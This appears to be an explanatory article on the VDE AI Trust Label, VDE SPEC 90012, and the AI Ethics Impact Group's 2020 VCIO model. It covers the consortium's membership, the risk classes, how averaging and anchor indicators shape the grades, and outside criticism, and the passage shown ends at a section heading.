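# The VDE AI Trust Label (VDE SPEC 90012) and the AI Ethics Impact Group

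## Who wrote the 2020 report and how it led to a VDE specification

The AI Trust Label is a planned product label for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its design is based on the energy label for household appliances, and it would grade a product from A to G on each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The rules for working out the grades are in VDE SPEC 90012, a free specification that VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, published in April 2022 with a group of companies and research institutes. The AI Ethics Impact Group, which VDE led with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, had proposed the method in April 2020 as the VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) model.

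VDE was founded in 1893 and had about 36,000 members in 2020. It tests products, supports research and helps write technical standards. It is the German member of the international electrotechnical standards body IEC and of the European standards bodies CENELEC and ETSI. The Bertelsmann Stiftung came to the subject from social policy, through its Ethics of Algorithms project, which studied how automated decisions affect society.

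### Many guidelines, few ways to check them

In April 2019 the Bertelsmann Stiftung published the Algo.Rules, nine principles for the ethical development of algorithmic systems, which it had drawn up with the think tank iRights.Lab. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* put the number of AI ethics guidelines at "well over a hundred" and noted that nearly all of them named the same few values, such as privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. It remained unclear how a company should put these values into effect, or how an outsider could tell whether it had. In its article on the project, also titled *From principles to practice*, the Stiftung conceded that it faced the same difficulty with its own principles.

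Sebastian Hallensleben, the VDE physicist who led the project, later illustrated the gap in his talks with a table of 21 well-known guidelines and position papers, reproduced in *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023). Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of them, but 19 have no notes on technical implementation and only four mention certification of AI products. The group thought this vagueness hurt everybody because companies feared new red tape, watchdogs had nothing to measure, and lawmakers did not know what to write into a regulation.

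Accounts differ slightly on who started the group. According to HLRS's *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre that took part, VDE initiated and organised it with the Stiftung. The Stiftung writes that it created the group in cooperation with VDE. Eleven of the report's seventeen authors worked at universities or research centres: ethicists from Tübingen, a philosopher of technology from Darmstadt, specialists in technology assessment from Karlsruhe, computer scientists from Kaiserslautern, and philosophers of computer simulation from Stuttgart. The other six came from VDE, the Stiftung and iRights.Lab, two from each, and none of the seventeen worked for a company that makes AI products.

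Several of them contributed earlier work. The VCIO model is based on what Christoph Hubig, the Darmstadt philosopher, had written about how people choose indicators for values. Tobias Krafft of Kaiserslautern had drafted a proposal with Katharina Zweig for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations on how to regulate algorithms, and this became the report's chart for sorting uses of AI by risk. Michael Puntschuh of iRights.Lab worked on both the report and the Algo.Rules, which contributed to the worked examples for transparency, justice and accountability. The group calls the findings of the Algo.Rules "essential" to the framework.

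The group started from three difficulties that any usable scheme would have to handle. First, values depend on context. A system for the courts needs more privacy and fairness than one that organises factory production, while in medicine reliability may come first. Values can also conflict, as when more transparency means less privacy. Second, AI systems are socio-technical, meaning their effects depend on the organisation around them as well as on data and code. A developer can make a system explainable, but the organisation using it still has to provide the explanations. Third, "ease of use" means different things to different parties. Vendors want little extra work, developers want plain guidance on dilemmas outside their training, buyers want to compare offers, and citizens want something they can understand immediately. The group proposed a label to address this third difficulty. To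 account for context, it proposed grading the system separately from its use and letting regulators decide which grades a given use requires.

Hallensleben told HLRS that the authors had timed the report for the European Commission's consultation on its White Paper on AI and had been talking to the Commission's key AI officials for several months.

### Hallensleben's case for description

Hallensleben is the first-named author of the 2020 report and led the project for the 2022 specification. In 2020 he was head of digitalisation and AI at VDE and convened two groups doing preparatory work for AI standards, one at CEN-CENELEC and one on AI ethics at the IEC. His *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice* states that by autumn 2022 he also chaired JTC 21, the joint committee in which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write standards for AI.

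He has since left VDE. The title slide of *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025), dated 8 May 2025, lists him as Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Resaro links his arrival to the opening of its Munich co-headquarters. The OECD's profile, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, lists the same job at the top, but a garbled sentence further down attaches the title to VDE. ETSI's biography, *Sebastian Hallensleben*, puts the VDE post in the past. He still chaired JTC 21 in the summer of 2026, when, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai that standardisation was expanding towards measurable quality, testing methods and use-case-driven approaches. VDE and its partners, by contrast, designed the label to describe a product regardless of its use.

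Hallensleben's argument for the label starts from three things a standard on AI ethics could do. It could set explicit ethical rules, for instance that a child matters more than an old person, or that 100 severe injuries are better than one death. It could regulate only how a company makes decisions, for instance by requiring an ethics board. The third option, which he chose, is to set a common way of describing a system, so that a buyer reads "Privacy A, Transparency D" and draws their own conclusion.

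The slides give little reasoning for the options, but Andreas Kaminski, the HLRS philosopher in the group, gave some. He thought it impossible to find rules that would be acceptable internationally and in every field of application. He also said that advisory boards inside companies could easily end up "pro forma and ineffective". The report expresses the same worry more harshly, arguing that requirements on process alone invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

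Describing a system without setting a required grade also keeps engineers out of a decision they have no mandate to make. On his slides, Hallensleben calls the choice of which grade is good enough for which use "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction". He made the same point to VDE's magazine when the specification was new. Strehlitz (2022) reports his view in *Trust in AI* that the specification makes fairness and transparency measurable but does not set how fair or transparent a system must be. Lawmakers can then require a certain level for a certain purpose if they wish.

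The division between measuring and judging is less clean than the slides suggest, as the group acknowledges in its 2020 report. The word "transparency" doesn't determine which questions to ask about a system or which answer deserves an A, so people have to choose. The group writes that choosing criteria, indicators and observables is as normative as choosing the values themselves, and it expected these choices to be made through deliberation and negotiation. If that is right, it matters a good deal who sits on the body that writes the questions, even when that body sets no minimum grade.

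### What a VDE SPEC is

The body in this case was a VDE SPEC consortium. *Erarbeiten und Veröffentlichen von VDE SPEC* (VDE, 2020), VDE's rules of procedure, describes how such a consortium works. Anyone can propose a specification on a technical or ethical subject. If VDE accepts the proposal, it draws up a business plan with the initiator, the person or organisation that signs the contract and advances the money. VDE then posts the plan on its website for four weeks. People who sign up in that time and accept the plan join the project group, possibly for a fee. The group writes the text and adopts it by consensus if possible. Otherwise, the chair decides how to proceed, and members who voted against publication are not listed as authors. Publishing a draft for outside comment is optional. VDE reviews each specification within two years and then confirms, revises, converts or withdraws it.

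VDE asks for at least three independent partners to develop a VDE SPEC, which takes two to three months on average and ten days at the shortest (*Frequently asked questions about VDE SPEC*, 2020).

Under VDE's rules, a VDE SPEC is not a standard, though it can be the starting point for one. Yet Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) repeatedly call their document "this standard" in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, the text of VDE SPEC 90012, and Hallensleben's slides use the term "consortial standard". The distinction matters because Hallensleben himself defines standardisation as building consensus among all relevant stakeholders, whereas VDE waives balanced membership for its specifications to keep the process agile.

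CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) explains that in a full European committee, each national standards body can send up to three delegates and vote. European partner organisations, including those that EU law recognises as representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, attend as observers. So a full standard guarantees these groups a hearing at European level, but not a vote.

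A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a particular law. Once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the EU AI Act. The European Files lists ten subjects, from risk management and data governance to cybersecurity, and JTC 21 is responsible for them.

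VDE SPEC 90012 carries no such presumption. The consortium tried to make it compatible with the AI Act, then still a proposal, and wanted one description to serve as both proof of compliance and a selling point. Christoph Peylo of Bosch, one of the two initiators, told an automotive audience in *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance* (Peylo, 2022) that the work was already on its way to becoming a European standard. Until it becomes one, A grades under the specification have no legal effect of their own.

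### Who joined in 2022 and who was missing

Hauschke and Hildebrandt list 22 people in the preface. Counted by employer, the two groups look quite different.

| Affiliation | 2020 report | 2022 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 11 | 5 |
| Companies (Bosch, BASF, Siemens, SAP, TÜV Süd) | 0 | 11 |
| VDE | 2 | 3 |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | 2 | 0 |
| iRights.Lab | 2 | 2 |
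| Digital Trust Forum | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 22 |

Seven of the report's authors also worked on the specification: Hallensleben and Andreas Hauschke of VDE; Hubig, the philosopher whose model the specification uses; Puntschuh; Paul Grünke from Karlsruhe; and Thilo Hagendorff and Wulf Loh from Tübingen. The chemicals company BASF sent four people and Siemens sent three. The initiators were Peylo and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum. Under VDE's rules, initiators are responsible for the contract and the advance financing.

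The 2022 list includes nobody from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, HLRS or Kaiserslautern. The one strand of the 2020 work that had begun as a commission for consumer organisations left with Kaiserslautern. Neither the 2022 list nor the 2020 one includes a consumer association or a trade union, but the 2020 report described its examples as work in progress for others to negotiate. In October 2022 VDE announced a partnership with a French programme. The statement, printed in Euro Security as *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022), described the German side as "industrial, academic and civil society partners". Of the ten it names, iRights.Lab comes closest to being a civil society partner. VDE's current page credits only the five companies.

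The AI Ethics Impact Group had asked for a different process. In 2020 its members wrote that the established bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, "must bring together all relevant stakeholders" to refine and complete the descriptions of the values. The Stiftung wanted the further work to be interdisciplinary and participatory.

There is still a good case for the small consortium. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission wants to cut that to four. VDE and its partners published a complete first version two years after the report. The people who would have to answer the questions about real products helped write them, so the questions ought to be answerable. Strehlitz also reports a hope that developers would use the grades as a to-do list for moving a system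 from an E to an A.

Drafting has not been especially broad in the larger process either. CEN-CENELEC counted more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries available to JTC 21 in 2025. But in October of that year its parent organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were so far behind on standards for the AI Act that they adopted exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed the openness of the process on 27 November 2026.

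Consumer groups are missing from the VDE list, but that does not prove that anyone kept them out. VDE's rules give outsiders four weeks to sign up, and a consumer association may not have noticed, or may have lacked the staff or money. Speed is a weaker excuse for not publishing a draft, since VDE's rules allow a comment period as short as two weeks. Companies that might put the label on their products were helping to decide what earns an A, and TÜV Süd sells the kind of testing that a label would require. Outside comment would have been an obvious check on those interests.

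## The VCIO model and the label proposed in 2020

The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted its model to define what a value means, show how to check whether a system fulfils it, and help people deal with conflicts between values. The model has four levels, each more concrete than the one above it. The example in the right-hand column comes from the group's table for transparency.

| Level | Definition | Example |
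|---|---|---|
| Value | A general ethical concern that should guide action | Transparency |
| Criterion | A condition that says what counts as fulfilling or violating the value | Disclosure of the origin of data sets |
| Indicator | A question whose answer is a sign of whether a system meets the criterion | Is the data's origin documented? |
| Observable | One of the graded answers to that question | Comprehensive logging of all data |

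People usually can't see directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they check an indicator, which in this example is the logs. A developer gets the best grade for logging all training and operating data and keeping version control of the data sets. The middle grade is for leaving the logging and version control to an intermediary, such as the data supplier. The worst grade is for using data that nobody controls or documents.

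A criterion typically needs several indicators, and one indicator can serve more than one criterion. The group's tables have 12 questions for transparency, 18 for justice and 14 for accountability. The number of possible answers varies by question. The question about who can get information on the data and the model has four: everyone, all people directly affected, only intermediaries such as regulators and courts, or nobody. The group shaded the answers from dark (best) to light (worst) and did not yet give them letters. It covered privacy, reliability and environmental sustainability in prose only.

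### Why each level needs a new decision

Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. The group illustrates this with sustainability. Hardly anyone opposes it, but people can still disagree about whether resource depletion is the right criterion for it. They then have to choose what to measure, which depends partly on what data they can get. So people have to negotiate each level separately, a process the philosopher Christoph Hubig calls "indicator politics".

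In the group's table for justice, the best answer to the question of whether the developer has analysed the training data for bias is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". For software that flags convicted people as likely to reoffend, demographic parity means flagging the same share of each ethnic group. Equality of odds means flagging the same share *t* of actual reoffenders in each group, and the same share *f* of people who do not reoffend. If a proportion *p* of a group reoffends, the software flags *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*) of that group. When *p* differs between two groups, this total can be equal for both only if *t* = *f*, and then the flags carry no information about who will reoffend. So where reoffending rates differ, no useful system can earn the top grade. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness to give up, because a commitment to justice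 does not by itself determine the choice.

Hubig uses a lake as an example. Someone who cares about sustainability may want it to have good water quality. People who drink from the lake will judge its quality by whether the water is fit to drink, but fishers will judge it by the food chain that supports the fish. The phosphate level is an indicator for both criteria, and a low level is better for drinking water than for fish. The same phosphate reading could therefore give the lake a good grade for drinking water and a poor grade for fishing. A more accurate measurement would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the lake is for.

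### What to do when values conflict

Such conflicts also arise between whole values, and the AI Ethics Impact Group expects regulators and users to resolve them. Regulators can rank the values for a given type of use, for example in negotiation with everyone affected. Users can rank them by their own preferences and may demand more than the legal minimum.

The group describes two ways to arrive at a ranking. The bottom-up way starts from urgency, putting a problem first if leaving it unsolved would make any further action difficult. The top-down way gives priority to values that matter beyond the present situation. These include option values, which concern how many courses of action remain open later, and legacy values, which concern people's ability to look back on their decisions and judge them. When reliability and privacy conflict, for instance, people should ask whether favouring one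 would narrow their future choices or make it harder to evaluate the consequences of what they did.

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to keep identifiable patient records so that it can investigate a diagnostic system's mistakes later. Keeping them lets the hospital correct the system and lets its doctors review past diagnoses, so option values and legacy values both favour reliability. For the patients, both favour privacy, because nobody can take back a leaked record, which leaves them with fewer options, and because they can't judge a use of their data that they never hear about. The result depends on whose options count, and the group writes only of "our" scope for action.

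The tests give the hospital a reason to prefer a reversible arrangement, such as keeping the records for a limited time with restricted access, to deleting everything at once or storing it indefinitely. They don't determine how long to keep the records or who should have access, so the hospital has to return to negotiation on those questions.

### The label and the risk matrix

The proposed label has one letter grade for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. An A means complete or nearly complete fulfilment. The group suggested five to seven grades, enough to tell products apart but few enough to take in at a glance. The label has no overall score, so a good grade for reliability cannot hide a bad one for privacy.

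The label grades a system separately from its use. The group's example is software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. The software gets the same rating whether a parole board uses it to help decide on release or an agency uses it to choose reintegration measures afterwards. A wrong prediction at a parole hearing can mean more time in prison, so a grade that is acceptable for choosing reintegration measures may be too low for parole decisions. According to the group, judging whether the system is ethical in a given situation requires combining the label with an assessment of the use.

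The group used Krafft and Zweig's risk matrix for that assessment. Its horizontal axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers damage to fundamental rights and social justice, the number of people affected, and effects on society as a whole, such as those of personalised political news. The group warns against simply multiplying damage by probability, because the product could be the same for going out without an umbrella before a storm as for a nuclear accident.

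The vertical axis is how much people depend on the decision, which has three parts. Control is whether a human acts on the output or the machine acts alone. Switchability is whether people can change to another system or avoid such decisions altogether, and redress is whether they can challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time. The group uses the word "vulnerability" for both axes, which is confusing. Hauer and Hustedt, two of the report's authors, are clearer in their *AI Ethics* slides, which put harm to individuals, groups and society on one axis and the individual's freedom of action on the other.

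The matrix has five classes. Krafft and Zweig placed five uses of the same recommendation algorithm on it. They rated clothing advertisements the least risky and access to medicines or therapies the most. Search results and advertisements for jobs and elections lie in between.

| Class | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No ethics rating. The group expected most AI systems to be here. |
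| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision process |
| 2 | Full disclosure of input data to an audience that the regulator chooses, and quality figures that authorities can recalculate for themselves |
| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with all information open to checking by at least a panel of experts |
| 4 | No AI. The example is autonomous weapons. |

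Class 3 also covers systems that people do not know about or that can work against their expectations. The group notes that many machine-learning methods could not meet the requirements of this class. A developer whose product falls into class 4 can redesign it to reduce the harm or the dependence until it fits class 3.

Regulators would link the classes to the label by setting minimum grades for each class. In the group's example, a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value. The group adds that the required grades could differ between values and between fields such as medicine and mobility. It leaves regulators to decide which uses belong in which class, preferably with scientific advice.

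The group's own tables do not fully maintain the division between system and use. The group writes that a system can be rated before anyone uses it. Yet one indicator for accountability is whether the "operating institution" has a system of central or shared responsibilities, and another is whether there is an ombudsperson. A parole board and a reintegration agency could give different answers about identical software. Either the vendor leaves such questions open until there is a customer, or the grade applies to the product and its operator together. The group had a good reason to include these questions, because it regarded AI systems as socio-technical, but including them is hard to reconcile with a label that never changes.

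### Averaging or minimum requirements

To put a single letter on the label for transparency, the AI Ethics Impact Group needed a rule for combining 12 answers. It considered two. Under averaging, good and bad grades offset each other, as when a D and a B in mathematics make a C. Under minimum requirements, a system must reach a certain level on the individual indicators to get a certain overall grade. The group compares this to ratings of water quality, in which a bad phosphate level lowers the result whatever the salt level. (For the fishers on Hubig's lake, the bad level might be the low one.)

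A value with four indicators graded A, A, A and D gets a B if the grades are averaged and rounded, but a D if the weakest indicator caps the grade.

The group recommended minimum requirements. It argued that all the indicators are equally important and that each is necessary for an ethical system, so none can make up for another. If a developer finds bias in a system and does nothing about it, the effect is the same as if it had never checked.

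That example is convincing, but the general argument is weaker. If an indicator is a necessary condition, failing it completely should rule out a good overall rating, but that doesn't mean a C on one question must rule out a B overall. The group also makes exceptions to its own rule. It allows for "compensation" between indicators in two footnotes, and suggests in a note to the transparency table that a model already widely used and well tested might not need additional testing. In that case, a good answer to one question reduces what the developer has to show on another.

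The group concedes that a vendor with a B for privacy has little reason to improve any single indicator beyond that, because the label would not show the improvement. It suggests adding a plus sign for a certain number of higher-graded indicators. The problem could be worse than the group says, because a vendor with one C that it cannot fix could also let its As and Bs slip to C without getting a lower grade on the label.

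The group left open where the minimums should lie. One method is to give every answer a letter, and the other is to list the answers each overall grade requires. The choice affects the proposed class 2 rule. If every answer has a letter and the lowest one counts, a B throughout would require at least a B on each of the 44 questions in the three finished tables, plus those still to come for the other values. The 2022 consortium chose averaging instead, with exceptions for what Hauschke and Hildebrandt call anchor indicators.

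The group hadn't worked out in detail who should do the grading. In a footnote it offers an "initial hypothesis" that grades A to D would require an independent assessment, while manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves. Independent checks would then cover the grades that vendors have most to gain from exaggerating. A vendor could still declare an E for a product that deserves a G, but few buyers would be much impressed by an E. The expense would fall on vendors who want to sell for sensitive uses, since a rule requiring a B for every value would mean an independent assessment of each one.

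### The Karlsruhe revision and an outside objection

Rafaela Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), who co-wrote the 2020 report *From Principles to Practice*, has since helped to revise its model. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) called the model "highly applicable and easy to understand", but they could not find any clearly stated principles in the 2020 report. They defined a value as a desirable state, which concerns what is good, and a principle as a guide to how people should act, which concerns what is right. They thought the step from a vague value straight to a criterion was too big, and noted that most guidelines on AI ethics already consist of principles.

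They therefore inserted principles between values and criteria and named the result VPCIO. It has only three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability become principles. Enhancing autonomy, for example, is a principle under well-being. One of its criteria is that the system enhances human decision-making, and one indicator for this criterion is whether the system encourages the user to make decisions. To earn an A, the system must give operators all the relevant information without steering them, and make it as easy to choose a different option as to accept a suggested one.

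Martin and colleagues developed the extended model around an AI-assisted robot that looks for radiological hazards before emergency crews go in, then applied it to a system that swaps faces in photographs. The failures they discuss are thought experiments. In one, the robot detects people of colour with a probability of 50% and other people with a probability of 95%. In another, the face-swapping system gives worse results when one face belongs to a person of colour and the other to a white person. Both systems fail the criterion of assuring fairness during development.

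The authors argue that the robot's failure should determine the overall grade for justice, because lives may depend on detection. For private entertainment, they think the failure could reasonably count as one grade among several, as long as the low grade for non-discrimination remains visible.

They also work through an example with letter grades. The robot gets a D for its protection against attacks, on a question where they would require at least a C, so the criterion fails. If the failure stops there, the principle above gets a C, and the broader principle above that and well-being as a whole both get a B. If the failure carries upwards, all three get a D. Martin and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own decisions about which indicators can make a criterion fail, at what grade, and how far up the failure should carry.

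They attribute the dilution of bad grades to both the 2020 report and the specification, but only the specification's averaging produces it. The minimum requirements of 2020 would already have capped the robot's grade. The added principles have little effect in these examples. The result depends on how many levels up a failure still affects the grade, and each extra level of averaging can remove its effect. If separate rules for each use let two vendors choose different indicators that can pull down a criterion's grade on their own, buyers can no longer compare the vendors' letter grades. The 2020 scheme avoids this by keeping the questions fixed and letting regulators vary the required grade.

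Another criticism comes from Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), who propose a rival method in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*. They object that it is unclear where the six values come from. The 2020 group mentions a "meta-analysis of relevant publications" without explaining how it did one. The complaint is fair, because the group refers readers to a published evaluation of ethics guidelines by Thilo Hagendorff, one of its members, but does not describe how it got from that evaluation to the six values. It can't have chosen them only by how often they appear in guidelines, because environmental sustainability, one of the six, is not among the values it found in nearly all guidelines.

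Corrêa and colleagues also object that the requirements are self-imposed. Companies, users or governments can each set their own minimum, and without an objective measure of risk, they fear the exercise "may become moot". The risk matrix partly addresses this by giving regulators a basis for setting minimums, but neither axis has a scale, and the group drew no exact lines between the classes. The group also expected organisations to start with their own checklist and stop there if the use seemed harmless. Until a regulator intervened, a company could have put its own product in class 0 and skipped the rating.

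## How VDE SPEC 90012 turns answers into grades

Version 1.0 of VDE SPEC 90012 consists mainly of 53 indicators, which Hauschke and Hildebrandt sort into 15 criteria and five values. Their tables assign a letter to every answer, which the 2020 tables did not.

| Value | Criteria (number of indicators) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Documentation of data sets (2), documentation of the system's operation (2), intelligibility (4), accessibility (4) | 12 |
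| Accountability | Processes in the life cycle (4), liability (2), human oversight (5) | 11 |
| Privacy | Process for handling data (1), protection of personal data (3), consent and information (4) | 8 |
| Fairness | Fairness during development (7), working and supply chain conditions (2), ecology (3) | 12 |
| Reliability | Robustness by design (8), robustness in operation (2) | 10 |

Indicator T1.1 is "Is the data's origin documented?" An A requires structured datasheets that detail who collected the data and how they collected and handled it. P1.1, "Does the organization comply to the GDPR?", refers to the EU's data protection law and has only two answers, yes (A) and no (G). F3.1, which covers the electricity for the data centres where the developers built the system, has an answer for every letter. At least 80% renewable energy earns a C, and less than 20% earns a G. An A requires 99%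 renewable energy and "climate positive" data centres, for instance because the operator offsets carbon or reuses waste heat.

The consortium wrote the questions for privacy and reliability that were missing in 2020. It renamed justice as fairness and made environmental sustainability, which had its own letter on the 2020 label, a criterion under fairness. It also removed the requirement that made the top grade for bias analysis impossible wherever groups differ in their underlying rates. Developers now commit to their own definition of fairness and choose metrics to match. The 2020 table for accountability included a question on whether money or insurance was available to pay for damage. The criterion "corporate/institutional liability" remains, but both its questions are now about a feedback channel.

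The specification is for products that need "a particularly demanding level of trust", but it has no test for which products these are. The consortium left out the 2020 risk classes and set no minimum grades. A newer VDE assessment, by contrast, starts with the use case and an analysis of possible damage, then moves on to quality.

### The calculation

An A counts as 0, a B as 1 and so on up to G, which counts as 6. The assessor works out each criterion in three steps:

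1. If the criterion has a negative anchor indicator and its grade is G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation stops. With any better grade, the anchor counts as an ordinary indicator.
2. If the criterion has a positive anchor indicator and its grade is A, the whole criterion gets an A.
3. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores, divides by the number of indicators used, rounds the result and turns it back into a letter.

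The assessor then repeats the third step on the criteria for each value, without anchors, to produce the letter on the label. (The instruction for values is to divide by the number of indicators, which must be a mistake for the number of criteria.) Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, compare the scheme to the Nutri-Score on food and describe an overall rating of the whole system, but the calculation ends with a separate letter for each of the five values.

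Hauschke and Hildebrandt give the example of one indicator graded A and another graded B. Their scores average 0.5, "which then is rounded to 1" and gives a B. The rule is to round to "the next integer", which could mean ordinary rounding or always rounding up, and the example fits both. If a value's three criteria are graded A, A and B, their average is 0.33, which gives an A with ordinary rounding and a B if the assessor always rounds up. Always rounding up would mean that one B among the indicators is usually enough to keep a product from getting an A for the whole value. Ordinary rounding is the more natural reading of "rounded average", and the calculations below use it.

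The tables mark nine indicators as skippable: five on human oversight, three on privacy and one on the working conditions of outside data labellers. If a skippable indicator doesn't apply, the assessor leaves it out of both the sum and the divisor. The spec also allows assessors to omit any indicator that doesn't apply "in specific cases". They would probably need this broader exception for A1.4, which covers the monitoring of systems that keep learning in use, because many products stop learning before release and the table doesn't mark A1.4 as skippable.

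When a product contains several models or data sets that would earn different grades on the same question, the lowest grade counts. For example, a product with nine well-documented data sets and one undocumented one gets a G for T1.1. The consortium used this weakest-link rule within each question but averaged across questions.

### What averaging does to a failure

The four products below are hypothetical and do not come from the specification. The last column uses the strictest form of the minimum-requirements rule, in which the grade can be no higher than the weakest indicator.

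| Product | Criterion scores | By averaging | By weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| G on all seven indicators for fairness during development, A on supply chain and ecology | 6, 0, 0 (average 2) | Fairness C | G |
| G on GDPR compliance, A on everything else in privacy | 6, 0, 0 (average 2) | Privacy C | G |
| G on checking the data for bias, A on everything else in fairness | 1, 0, 0 (average 0.33) | Fairness A | G |
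| G on monitoring and on plans for failure, A on all design indicators | 0, 6 (average 3) | Reliability D | G |

The developers of the first product have not considered who it affects, have no definition of fairness and have never looked for bias. They still get a C because they monitor their suppliers, use green electricity and recycle their hardware. On the 2020 label, green electricity and recycling would have raised only the grade for environmental sustainability.

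In the third case, the score for the development criterion is 6/7, or 0.86, which rounds to a B. The average of that B and two As rounds to an A, so the fairness grade no longer shows the failure. If the assessor always rounded up, fairness would get a B.

Averaging by criterion also gives the questions very different weights. Each of the seven questions on fairness during development determines 1/21 of the grade for fairness. If a company does all its data labelling itself, it can skip the question on outside labellers, and the remaining question on supply chains then determines a third of the grade, as much as the seven development questions combined.

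Hauschke and Hildebrandt average the criteria because they "all have the same significance". The AI Ethics Impact Group had argued for minimum requirements from nearly the same premise, but Hauschke and Hildebrandt do not discuss that argument. Equal importance isn't enough to decide between averaging and minimum requirements, because criteria can be equally important whether or not a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

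There is a good practical case for averaging. The developers of the first product could raise their C to a B by moving two of the seven answers from G to A. If the weakest indicator capped the grade, the label would not change until they had dealt with all seven. That rule would also produce odd results because the questions are so varied. A bank could test its credit model thoroughly for discrimination and still get a G for fairness because it did not know in detail where its electronic waste went.

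But the developers with the new B would still have five Gs out of seven, and the label wouldn't show this. Averaging makes sense for matters of degree, such as how easily people can reach a feedback channel, but much less for breaking the law or never looking for bias, because good conduct elsewhere can't make up for either.

### Anchors that hardly appear

The consortium had a tool for such cases, the negative anchor. It resembles what the AI Ethics Impact Group had called a "killer" effect, in which a result beyond an agreed limit overrides the others. But version 1.0 marks none of its 53 indicators as a negative anchor.

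In 2023 Hallensleben still presented anchors as a working part of the scheme. His slides for a July summer school and a September conference in Brussels, *Trust in the Digital Space & Artificial Intelligence* (Hallensleben, 2023), show the question about the data's origin as a negative anchor and a "necessary condition" for the questions that follow it. In the published table, the same question is an ordinary indicator. A product with a G on that question and As on everything else in transparency gets a D for data documentation and a B for transparency. With the anchor from the slides, it would get a G for data documentation and a C for transparency.

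Even that correction would be modest, and an anchor would change nothing in the GDPR case. P1.1 is the only indicator in its criterion, so a G there already makes the criterion a G. That G is diluted one level up, when the criteria are combined into a grade for the value, and the rules don't allow anchors at that level. To stop a company that breaks data protection law from getting a C for privacy, the consortium would have to let some criteria cap the grade for their value.

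The only positive anchor is P2.1, on how anonymous the data is. If a developer can justify claiming that the data set contains no personal data, the criterion for protecting personal data gets an A whatever the other two answers are. This is reasonable for the question about extracting personal data from the finished system, since there should be none to extract. It is riskier for the other question, about defending the live system against attacks. A voice assistant might be trained on synthetic speech and still record real people in their homes. If assessors apply P2.1 only to the training data, the assistant could get an A without any access control.

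### Questions about records

Most of the 53 questions are about whether an organisation has documented, assessed or published something, and few are about how the product behaves. The specification defines accuracy as the share of data that a system classifies correctly, but no indicator requires a particular level of it. For an A on the quality of development, the developers must justify their choice of metrics and test the system live across its intended conditions and foreseeable situations beyond them, but the specification sets no pass mark for these tests. Only the renewable energy indicator has numerical thresholds.

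The same applies to fairness. To earn an A for fairness metrics, developers must use several of them, develop them with the people concerned, document them well and make them public. The grade doesn't depend on the results. The robot that Martin and colleagues imagined, which detects people of colour half as reliably as it should, could earn an A if its developers measured the gap properly and published it.

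The strangest case is P2.2, under privacy, which covers extracting personal data from the system. The worst answer is that the developer has taken no measures. A system from which anyone can "easily" extract personal data gets a better grade if a public report explains the risk.

One reason to ask about records is that no single accuracy figure would suit both a lawnmower and a credit model. Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on the use, which the consortium deliberately left out. Records are also easier to inspect than behaviour, and a company that has to write down its tests may find problems by doing so. But buyers will expect a reliability grade to mean that the product works reliably, when an A is better evidence that its makers took reliability seriously. Scher and colleagues warn that an evaluation of reliability stays superficial unless the framework gives the evaluator enough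 technical detail, and that not all of the seven frameworks they surveyed do so for every dimension.

Some of the wording leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. In A3.2, a system gets an A if the intended user understands it with "no effort" and a B if it takes "little effort", a distinction on which two honest assessors could easily disagree.

### Who checks the answers

The specification does not name anyone who must check the answers. It omits the 2020 idea of independent assessment for the better grades, so a vendor could apply the rules to its own product. Hallensleben treated certification as a separate layer. His July slides show two routes to the label: a declaration based on the company's own evaluation, or an audit by an approved certification body. Keeping certification separate lets a small firm's internal review and a formal audit use the same questions, with the drawback that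 the same A could come from either.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) interviewed practitioners about AI labels and found that trust depended most on a label's usability and on the credibility of the authority responsible for it. The interviewees disagreed on whether self-certification was enough. They were discussing AI labels in general, but their views suggest that the choice between the two routes could affect buyers' trust as much as the calculation does.

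Partial labels add another gap. A supplier can prove the grades for its component, and the company that builds the component into a product can then use them "without having to perform a further check". This avoids duplicate work if someone independent has examined the component, but if the supplier did its own grading, the final product's label relies on grades that nobody else has checked.

### How its idea of transparency compares

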